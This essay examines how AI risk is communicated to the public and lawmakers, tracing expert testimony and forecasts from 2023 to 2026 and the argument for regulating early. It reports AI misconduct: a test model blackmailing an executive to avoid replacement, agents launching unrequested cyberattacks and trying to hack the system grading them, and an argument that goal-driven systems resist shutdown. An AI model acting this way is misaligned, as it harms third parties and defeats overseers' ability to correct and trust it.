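# Communicating AI risk to the public and policymakers: present harm, future danger and the case for acting now

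## Terms, audiences and kinds of evidence

Communicating AI risk means explaining to the public and lawmakers what harm artificial intelligence does or might do, how likely that harm is, and what they could do about it. Since 2023 much of this communication has taken an unusual form, the forward-looking warning, in which the speaker says that present AI systems are not very dangerous but later ones could be, perhaps soon. The speaker usually adds that governments should write rules now. Researchers have only recently begun to test how people react to such warnings, so much of the useful evidence comes from older work on climate change, public health and political advertising.

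In July 2023, the chief executive of Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, told senators that the models then available showed only "nascent signs of risk" in helping people misuse biology, but that models two to three years later carried a substantial risk (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He said this called for an urgent policy response, including compulsory safety tests. That December, his co-founder Kaplan (2023) made a milder case in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, writing that existing systems posed no "imminent concern" but that the groundwork for safe successors had to start at once.

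Other warnings concern harm that has already happened. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) told a Senate subcommittee about his son Adam, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. He blamed ChatGPT by name and made one request, that OpenAI either guarantee it is safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. A senator could doubt how far the chatbot caused the death, or dislike the remedy, but did not have to accept any prediction about the future to want to act.

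Amodei's listeners had to accept a forecast, a mechanism and a deadline. His forecast rested on growth in computing. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model grew two to five times each year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates increase effective computing roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 400 times over two years. That range is wide, and listeners who accept it must still accept that more computing brings dangerous abilities.

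The mechanism is the account of how a more capable system would do harm. Misuse by a terrorist is fairly easy to picture, but loss of control is harder. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), the computer scientist told the same senators that he had spent a decade on the question of how people can keep power, permanently, over entities stronger than themselves. For some years, speakers could cite mostly staged tests. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), by Anthropic's head of policy, describes one in which the company's best model, facing replacement at a fictional firm, sometimes tried to blackmail an executive. Clark added that nobody had yet seen this behaviour in the real world. By September 2026, speakers could cite a less artificial case. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) mentions a senator's investigation into OpenAI after one of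 its systems hacked another AI company on its own.

The deadline for acting is a separate claim, because a person can believe the forecast and the mechanism and still prefer to wait. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei recalled how hard it had been to persuade policymakers who looked only at what AI could do at the time, and noted that Congress can take several years to act. By the time he wrote this, he thought the risks had arrived. Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, described the habit of waiting to reporters in a story carried by ABC News: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

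Doubts about the three claims compound. If a listener gives each claim an independent 70% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 34%. Whether that is high enough to justify a law is a separate judgment.

### The main terms

Present harms are harms that AI already causes, or that people widely believe it causes, such as job loss, bias, deepfakes and harm to children. Adam Raine's death is an example, by his father's account. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. An example would be a highly autonomous system that its developers can no longer correct or switch off, and that permanently displaces human decision-making.

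Many AI risks fall between present harms and human extinction. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen would be a future catastrophe, but most versions of it would not end humanity, so a warning about the future need not be about extinction. In 2023, Amodei most wanted senators to focus on this middle ground. Some harms also span more than one period. He noted that effects on employment probably take a different form in each. Ordinary people do seem to distinguish the two extremes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran a factor analysis, a check on which survey answers rise and fall together, and found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed distinct groups.

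Framing means choosing which true aspects of an issue to stress, and this choice can change how people judge it. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, the political scientist Schiff (2024) identifies innovation (growth and productivity), ethics (bias, rights, safety) and competition (the contest with China) as three frames in US debate about AI. Clark used the competition frame when he testified to a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, at a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". He presented federal safety testing as part of winning the contest with China. A witness before a committee on children could use a different frame to ask for the same testing.

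Concern is how worried people say they are when asked, and salience is how high the issue ranks among everything else they care about. A person can tell a pollster that AI is very dangerous and then vote entirely on the price of groceries. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll on concern, in which more than half of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. It also cites a claim about salience by Senator Bernie Sanders, who said AI had become a major campaign issue across the country in the midterm elections. When salience is low and the subject is technical, officials and industry tend to settle policy among themselves. Schiff calls this pattern "board room politics", a term taken from earlier political science.

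### Speakers and audiences

A speaker may want different things from the public, legislators and legislative staff. The public can make an issue matter at elections, and legislators can sponsor and pass bills. Staff get less attention in public debate, but they read the briefings, draft the text of bills and decide much of what reaches the legislator.

Researchers mostly want legislators to take a technical problem seriously and to fund or require work on it. They want legislators' staff to get the technical wording right, and they want understanding from the public more than pressure. But researchers disagree about the size of the risk. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was; the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares (2026) in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public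 Event*. A gap like that appears when a minority gives very high estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Knowing the arguments may raise worry, or worried people may be more likely to read them, and a survey taken once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

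Company heads want legislators to pass some rules and not others. Clark asked for export controls on chips, federal capacity to test models and faster government adoption of AI. By 2026 Amodei was asking for a system modelled on aviation safety, with compulsory outside testing of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) and government power to block a release. Exchanges with legislative staff are more detailed. Amodei had offered senators private briefings in 2023, and Anthropic published its own legislative proposal in 2026. Companies also need the public's custom and trust, but 74% of Americans in the poll Newsweek cites do not trust the leaders of AI companies.

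Company heads can also change what they ask for when the political climate changes. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators that he supported licensing for some models. Two years later, with another party in power, he told senators that requiring prior government approval would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, 2025). In September 2026, he was again among the executives calling for more oversight.

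Campaign groups depend more heavily on the public, because voters who care are their main source of influence over legislators. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, offered senators some reassurance in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*. He argued that current systems, with further refinement, could deliver nearly all the benefits people hope for, so nobody needs the more powerful and more dangerous kind. Staff might turn such a limit into bill text. Commentators who share the worry often want company witnesses to be blunter. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Clark kept trying to reassure the House committee. But Representative Neal Dunn, after hearing that testing might reduce the risks, replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

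Critics of these warnings want legislators and their staff to use their limited time on present harms, and want the public to distrust talk of doomsday. For example, a 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive. Many critics hold the distraction hypothesis, the claim that such talk draws attention away from present harms. Others object to the stories told on both sides. The 25 scholars interviewed in 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) disliked stories of AI as either a miracle cure or a menace, and blamed technology companies, the media and science fiction for them.

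### What each kind of study can show

Nearly all the evidence about which messages work comes from six research designs. Researchers use them to answer different questions, and much confusion comes from reading the results of one as if they came from another.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Whether a message caused people's answers to change | Whether the change, usually small, lasts |
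| Forced-choice message test | Which message people prefer within a set | Whether any message in the set changes minds |
| Focus group | The reasons people give, in their own words | How many people share those reasons |
| Before-and-after survey without a control group | Whether answers moved | What moved them |
| Repeated poll | The trend in a population | The cause of the trend |
| Field experiment on officials | Whether a message changes real behaviour | Whether that behaviour matters for policy |

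Nobody can observe how the same person would answer a question both after seeing a message and without seeing it. A randomised experiment addresses this by letting chance decide who sees the message. The two groups will then be alike on average, so the answers of people who did not see the message indicate how the others would have answered without it. The average treatment effect is the mean answer in the group that saw the message minus the mean answer in the group that did not.

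Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five news items about existential risk, showed a control group nothing, and had both groups rate AI's capability to cause such harm from 1 to 5. In one study the effect was 0.28, meaning that the headline group's average rating was higher by a little over a quarter of one step on the scale. The averages might have been 2.78 and 2.50, for example (these levels are invented). The same difference could arise if, in a group of 100, 28 people rose by one point and 72 did not change, or if 40 rose and 12 fell. The study had 3,000 participants in four groups. If each group had 750 people and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) was 1.2, the standard error would be 1.2 × √(2/750), or about 0.06, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.40. The effect is therefore modest but clearly above zero.

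Modest effects are normal. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, researchers randomly assigned 1,000 climate sceptics to read one of 60 articles on climate change or one of two control articles. The climate articles raised an index of beliefs, policy support, actions and donations by 0.072 standard deviations. A rise of 0.230 in the belief that climate change is urgent drove the result, so a reader who becomes more worried may not also support a new law.

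Most such experiments are also very brief. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* includes a review of a decade of persuasion experiments in the journal *PNAS*, in which the median exposure was 101 seconds. Experiments on individuals also cannot establish what happens to institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that headlines might not reduce readers' worries about present harms, but public debate could still shift funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

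Campaigns often rely on message tests instead, because they are inexpensive and produce a ranking. In a forced-choice test, such as the common MaxDiff format, people pick the most compelling message from a small set. One message has to rank first, even if none would persuade anyone. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* explains that health researchers distinguish perceived effectiveness (how persuasive people rate a message) from actual effectiveness (whether it changes attitudes, intentions or behaviour).

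Messages that people rate as more persuasive may not have a larger effect. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports that, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people rated several short health messages as more persuasive than a standard one. In later experiments, four of these messages raised people's intention to follow health guidance compared with seeing no message, but none was consistently more effective than the standard message. However, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites work by Ma and colleagues in which the anti-vaping advertisements that people rated more persuasive also did more to lower their susceptibility to vaping much later. Ratings are therefore probably somewhat informative, but choosing the most effective message may bring little benefit. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference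 to Persuasiveness*, a review of meta-analyses, found little difference in persuasiveness between message designs.

Focus groups are good for finding out why a message fails. A participant might say that "two years" sounds like a sales pitch, which a rating scale would not reveal. But if four out of ten participants say this, it doesn't follow that 40% of voters agree, because recruiters choose small groups for conversation and one confident speaker can sway the rest.

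The survey that Kestin and Soares ran at a Harvard book talk shows why a control group matters. Among 89 attendees who answered before and after, the mean estimate of existential risk rose by six percentage points. The median rose by 20 points, because the survey sorted answers into wide bands and the median answer moved up by one band. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. The attendees had chosen to come, and some may have felt pressure to give a higher number after an hour of argument for one, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Without a similar group that heard a different talk, nobody can say how much of the rise the argument itself produced.

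Polls avoid the problem of a self-selected audience by sampling a whole population, and repeating a question shows a trend if the wording and the population stay the same. If concern rises between March and October, the cause could be a company's warning, a cyberattack, layoffs or an election campaign, and the poll cannot show which. Researchers have asked several groups whether they agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Among US voters, 70% agreed in 2023, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93% of the book-talk audience before the talk began. These three figures do not show a trend, because each comes from a different population.

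In a field experiment on officials, researchers randomly vary a real message to legislators' offices and record what the offices do. The officials usually do not know they are in a study, so they have little reason to change their behavior for it. However, the outcomes researchers can count tend to be opened emails, clicks and replies, and a staff member opening an email is weak evidence that a legislator will change a vote. Observational studies can be broader in scope but provide weaker evidence about cause. Schiff compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019 to see whose attention shifted first. He cautions that such data are better evidence that the two agendas move together than that one causes the other.

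## What experts have said about present and future danger, 2023 to 2026

A complete warning about future danger from AI covers what present systems can do, what later ones could do, and how soon. Experts' warnings since 2023 have differed widely on these points, and many have left one out.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was one of the first warnings to reach a wide public. It appeared on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

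The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" made a fairly modest claim about the systems of the day, that they were becoming competitive with people at general tasks. It also said that labs were racing to build minds that nobody, including the builders, could understand or reliably control. It put its most frightening points as questions, such as whether people should develop minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them, and gave no date. Its demand for a pause also suggests that later systems were the main worry, since it would have left GPT-4 on the market and stopped only the training of more powerful systems.

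Nine days later, the institute answered critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). It listed harms that AI systems of any capacity already cause, including discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers, and called present and future problems "not mutually exclusive". It assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that rivals the best humans at almost any task, was possible and would come sooner than many expected, but acknowledged that it might be wrong.

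The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center, a US non-profit, kept the statement short because experts found it hard to voice their worst fears, and it wanted to show how many shared them.

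The sentence doesn't mention present systems or give a date, so people who expect disaster in three years and people who see a 1% chance of it in fifty can both sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) does tie the risk to "advanced, future AI systems". In it, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place", and the center added that society must also deal with the harm AI was already doing.

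### Three witnesses in July 2023

On 25 July 2023, Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. All three wanted regulation soon, but they described the AI systems of the time differently.

Amodei sorted risks by when he expected them. The short-term risks, such as bias, breaches of privacy, false statements and propaganda, were already present or about to be. The medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction. The long-term risks came from systems that act with growing autonomy and included, at the extreme, a threat to humanity. He thought these too abstract to legislate on directly, and suggested that governments treat the nearer risks as practice for them.

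His warning about biology came from a six-month study that Anthropic ran with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The team found that AI models could supply some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". He based his two-to-three-year warning on extrapolation from this result, assuming that developers added no safeguards. He described the findings only in outline because the details were sensitive, so senators could not use his testimony to check the extrapolation.

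He was more specific under questioning, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing. He told senators to aim at 2025 or 2026 for the biological risks, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and said that without restraints by then, "we're going to have a really bad time". He also compared this with the time governments need, saying he thought new American chip factories would take five to seven years, longer than the period he was warning about.

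Amodei was much calmer about the present danger from autonomous AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked him about AutoGPT, a program that turns an ordinary chatbot into an agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself. Amodei replied that such systems did not yet work very well and that he did not see "a particularly high amount of danger" in them, but that they showed where the technology was heading, which worried him. He expected the risks from truly autonomous models to arrive somewhat later than two to three years out, though perhaps not much later. He also said that models released for anyone to download had posed limited risks so far, but that the path was dangerous.

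In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) placed more of the danger in the present. He wrote that bad actors could use existing systems to cause deliberate harm, and that unintended harm, such as a loan algorithm biased against people of colour, occurred frequently. He treated only loss of control as a future danger, and thought it could emerge "in as little as a few years".

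Bengio explained how the danger could arise by separating an AI system's goals from its ability to achieve them. Developers can improve the ability without getting the goals right. He compared writing a goal to writing a contract, because no one can list every circumstance and the other party can obey the letter while defeating the purpose. A system that needs to keep running to reach its goal also has a reason to resist being switched off. People usually fix a loophole only after someone has exploited it, and Bengio feared that with superhuman AI there might be few chances to do so.

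Bengio had recently shortened his forecast for human-level AI. He used to expect it in a few decades to a century, and now expected it in a few years to a couple of decades. A five-year timeline worried him most, because scientists and regulators would probably need longer to prepare. He acknowledged a lot of uncertainty about the most extreme risks. At the hearing he estimated that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100", but he did not explain the calculation to the senators.

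Of the three, Russell was the most sceptical that the existing technology would lead to AGI. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he said language models were probably one part of what AGI would require, but they could not deliberate for long or make complex plans, and they still failed at adding numbers with many digits. He also reported that an average human player could beat a supposedly superhuman Go program by playing in an unusual style. He thought that more data and computing power would probably not be enough, and that nobody could predict when the missing breakthroughs would come.

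Russell argued that because the date was unpredictable, it is much better to prepare early and find there was time to spare than to prepare too late. His example was nuclear power. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about this the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One example cannot show how often experts are wrong in this way, and critics could list predicted breakthroughs that never came. But Russell needed only the weaker claim that a leading expert's confident "not soon" is a poor guarantee.

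Russell also thought current systems could do harm. He wanted regulators to remove from the market any system that defamed real people or gave guidance on biological weapons. He and Bengio cited an experiment in which MIT students with no special training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens and gave advice on how to obtain them. Russell and Bengio presented this as an existing danger, while Amodei, speaking the same afternoon, described first signs of danger. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Amodei's team had studied the hardest laboratory steps, and a chatbot can give a novice alarming information well before it can get the novice through those steps.

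Listeners changed the warnings further within a day or so, with Senator Blumenthal making the danger sound nearer and a newspaper making it sound more distant. In his opening statement, which Hendrix (2023) reproduces in *Transcript*, Blumenthal said of the danger, "It's not even the future. It's here and now." He put the worst biological threats at two years away, perhaps less, although Amodei had written two to three years. When Blumenthal later said that all three witnesses seemed to agree that superhuman AI was perhaps just a couple of years off, Bengio pointed out that it could also be a couple of decades. The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) quoted Amodei's finding that AI could fill in some of the steps, but summarized his view as being that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon.

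### January 2026: "considerably closer to real danger"

Amodei published his next major warning, a 20,000-word essay, on 26 January 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) begins with rules for discussing AI risk, which makes it partly a work on communication.

He wanted speakers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He said some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and calling for extreme measures without evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was bound to follow, and that by 2025 and 2026 politicians were mostly thinking about AI's opportunities. But the technology had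 advanced, and he judged the world "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

This account of the backlash is hard to test, because governments also had economic reasons to change course and the US had a new president. Amodei did not say whom he meant by the least sensible voices. He had signed the extinction statement himself and had told the Senate about threats to humanity, so he was presumably complaining about tone and remedies more than about the size of the risk.

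Amodei was worried about what he called powerful AI, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work on its own for days or weeks and use anything a person can use through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies that could cooperate, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He thought it might be only one to two years away, though it could be considerably further. He added that he did not mean to convey certainty, or even likelihood.

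Although he considered the danger much closer than in 2023, he thought much stronger action would need stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed in January 2026. He saw a decent chance that such action would eventually be justified. Until then he favoured light rules that would also help people find out whether that evidence existed.

### September 2026: a resignation and a call to slow down

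Eight months later he changed that answer. Earlier that week, one of his employees had said something harsher. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) gives his reasons as unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate what AI can do. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts.

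Coxon's warning concerns the present in a different sense from most earlier warnings. When he says that AI companies are gambling with people's lives, he is calling their current conduct dangerous, even if the harm comes later. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that anyone under pressure to race has to cut corners. Because he gave up his equity to leave, it is hard to accuse him of promoting his employer's product, though this does not make his forecasts more accurate.

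Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger's statement may be more telling than Coxon's. Employees who resign usually have complaints, but Hubinger was a senior researcher who had stayed, had good reason to defend the company, and was speaking about his own field.

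In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, dates the essay to Saturday 12 September and reports that the leaders of other large AI companies joined the call. One of the two reasons Amodei gave for changing his mind was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He attributed this mainly to AI systems increasingly helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

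His other reason was an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents, which Amodei calls a swarm, launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed, and the group tried to hack the system grading its work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

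The swarm in the mid-2026 incident did almost no damage. Amodei believes that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment (the gap between what it pursues and what its developers want) could have done catastrophic damage. Because capability is growing faster than before, he worries that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He also does not treat the incident as one company's mistake, since similar though less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

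The incident is good evidence for the mechanism in Amodei's warning but rather weak evidence for its deadline. The agents attacked real targets without being instructed to, so the central fact no longer comes from a staged test. But the argument has several weak points. Misalignment may not stay the same, because developers may reduce it after a fright like this one, or more capable systems may hide it better. Defenders will also have more capable AI. And the figure of 6 to 12 months is explicitly a worry, whereas in 2023 Amodei gave the growth rates behind his forecast.

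He also explained why he was asking for a slowdown now, when others had asked for one in 2023. He thinks a slowdown made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from current models, and believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

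This is a reasonable answer about laboratory research, but the signatories of the pause letter also wanted time for shared safety protocols, outside audits, new regulators and liability rules, all of which people can work on before dangerous models exist. The institute had admitted that this would take longer than six months. In his 2026 essay, Amodei lists more time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down. He had also told the Senate in 2023 that rigorous safety standards might lead to a substantial slowdown, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". His two positions are compatible if he objected to a pause for its own sake and accepted one that followed from failed tests, but they are still further apart than the phrase "made little sense" suggests.

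He proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the speed of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators regardless of what other companies did.

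### November and December 2026: slowing down without stopping

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing human abilities in one field after another. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But he described the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and now wanted laws to limit the speed of progress, whereas in January he had wanted light regulation. By then, outside evaluators had begun working with Anthropic, as he had promised in September.

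Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practice woefully inadequate. But he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, leaving the economic and social ones. So as late as 2 December 2026, one of the industry's more severe critics was still warning about future danger.

Mowshowitz gives safeguards most of the credit for the limited harm so far, whereas Amodei's argument about the swarm implies that limited ability kept the damage small. Developers can try to improve safeguards as their models advance, but limited ability provides less protection with each advance.

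The table lists the main statements by date.

| Date | Source | Present systems | Later systems | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Becoming competitive with people at general tasks | Might outnumber and replace people | No date |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Not mentioned | Risk of extinction | No date |
| 25 July 2023 | Amodei, on biology | First signs of risk | Could supply every missing step | 2 to 3 years |
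| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary Committee record: Amodei, on autonomy | No particularly high danger | Hard to control | Somewhat more than 2 to 3 years |
| 25 July 2023 | Bengio | Deliberate misuse already possible | Loss of control | A few years at the earliest |
| 25 July 2023 | Russell | Bias, manipulation, defamation, help with pathogens | Catastrophe, up to extinction | Unpredictable |
| 26 January 2026 | Amodei | Closer to real danger, but too little evidence for drastic rules | Millions of cooperating copies smarter than Nobel laureates | Perhaps 1 to 2 years |
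| 8 September 2026 | MPR News: Coxon | Companies already develop AI unsafely | People underestimate its power | Reckless conduct now |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | Misaligned agents did minimal damage | A swarm could take over the internet | 6 to 12 months |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Surpassing people in one field after another | Full recursive self-improvement, unless laws prevent it | No date, but the most treacherous stretch is now |
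| 2 December 2026 | Mowshowitz | Safeguards solve most problems in practice | Even Anthropic's best practice is inadequate | No date |

The change from "not yet" to "now" is clearest for autonomous behaviour and cyberattacks. In 2023, Amodei saw little danger in agents, and in 2026 he based his call for a slowdown on what agents had done. The change is less clear for biological weapons, since his September essay still lists bioterrorism among the risks to guard against. None of these speakers claims that any existing system could cause human extinction. Audiences told only that experts now consider AI dangerous could easily miss these differences.

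### How the earlier forecasts turned out

Amodei's forecast about biology is the most specific of those from 2023, and it runs to the end of 2026. No large-scale biological attack with help from AI had come to light by early December. But he had predicted a capability, and only if developers added no safeguards, so the lack of an attack does not refute the forecast. The capability seems to have come roughly on schedule. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. That is weaker evidence than showing that the model would help, and the judgment came from Amodei's own company.

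A warning of this form is hard to test, because an attack would confirm it, but the absence of one might only mean that safeguards worked. Outsiders can check it properly only if someone measures the capability separately from the harm, for example by testing how much further novices get with a model than without one. To his credit, Amodei asked for public money for this kind of measurement in 2023.

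His forecast about autonomy held up well, though it was vague enough to be fairly safe. In July 2023 he expected trouble somewhat more than two to three years away, and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident came about three years later. The incident also resembled something Russell had described. At the same hearing, he proposed a compulsory kill switch for systems that break into other computers, which sounded like science fiction to many people in 2023.

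Russell's doubts about the technology have held up less well. The weaknesses he listed have largely gone, and language models now add long numbers, reason at length before they answer and carry out plans with many steps. Whether this refutes him is debatable, because he wrote that more data and computing power would not be enough by themselves, and developers have since added other methods, notably training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. In his testimony, he also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who correctly predicted that the chatbots of 2023 would look trivial within a couple of years.

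The six-month pause never happened. Blumenthal had told the witnesses that he did not expect one, and he compared the industry to a gold rush. The signatories thought time was running out, while Amodei thinks they would have wasted the extra time. Their disagreement remains unresolved because nobody can say whether a pause would have helped.

Several forecasts are still open. The five-year case that worried Bengio runs to July 2028. Amodei's forecast of powerful AI in one to two years, counted from his January essay, ends between January 2027 and January 2028. His warning about a swarm that could take over the internet can be checked between March and September 2027. But as with his forecast about biology, if companies slow down as he asks and the harm does not occur, that will not show whether he was right.

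## The case for regulating before the danger arrives

Some listeners hear a contradiction when an expert says that AI is not very dangerous yet and that governments should regulate it now. The two claims fit together if a law takes longer to arrive than the danger does. Speakers rarely set out the whole argument, but it needs roughly four premises:

1. AI capabilities grow quickly.
2. Laws take years to write, pass and put into effect.
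3. Some of the possible harms cannot be undone.
4. Some measures cost little, or are useful even if the forecast is wrong.

The conclusion is that governments should start regulating now, at least with the measures in the fourth premise. Someone who accepts all four premises has a good reason to make companies report accidents, which is cheap, but needs a further argument for licensing because it costs more.

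### How long a law takes

Suppose that some AI capability doubles every six months and that a law takes three years from first draft to enforcement. Both numbers are assumptions. Three years contain six doublings, and 2⁶ is 64, so the law will first apply to systems 64 times as capable, on that measure, as the ones its drafters knew. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Capability doubles every | Law takes 1 year | Law takes 3 years | Law takes 5 years |
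|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 times | 4,096 times | About 1 million times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 64 times | 1,024 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 5.7 times |

A system that scores 64 times as high is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous. An AI agent that can work alone for an hour instead of a minute can do new kinds of damage, but a chatbot that writes 64 times as much text may be no more dangerous.

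Delay is still risky when the date of the danger is uncertain. Suppose the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next six years, and a law again takes three. If legislators start today, the law comes first in half of the cases. If they wait a year for better evidence, it comes first in a third, and if they wait two years, in a sixth. Russell used the same reasoning in 2023 when he advised preparing early for an unpredictable breakthrough.

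There is decent evidence for the first premise, though much of it comes from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides a better one. It found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

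The European Union's AI Act supports the second premise. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT began a year later. In the US, lawmakers draft AI bills faster than they vote on them. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, the sponsors of one federal AI bill reworked it in seven weeks. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. That same week, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed three Senate proposals, including a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, and found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

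The delay can be much shorter than three years, however. In March 2020, when the pandemic was already killing people, Congress passed a two-trillion-dollar relief package within weeks. An AI disaster would probably speed up legislation too, which is why the third premise matters. If the harm can be repaired, a country can wait for the disaster and then legislate quickly. But nobody can recall a released pathogen, or a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) thousands of people have downloaded. Many other AI harms, such as those from a biased loan algorithm, are easier to stop, so acting early on them needs a different justification.

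### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with regulating any new technology. Early on, people can change the technology easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, businesses, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

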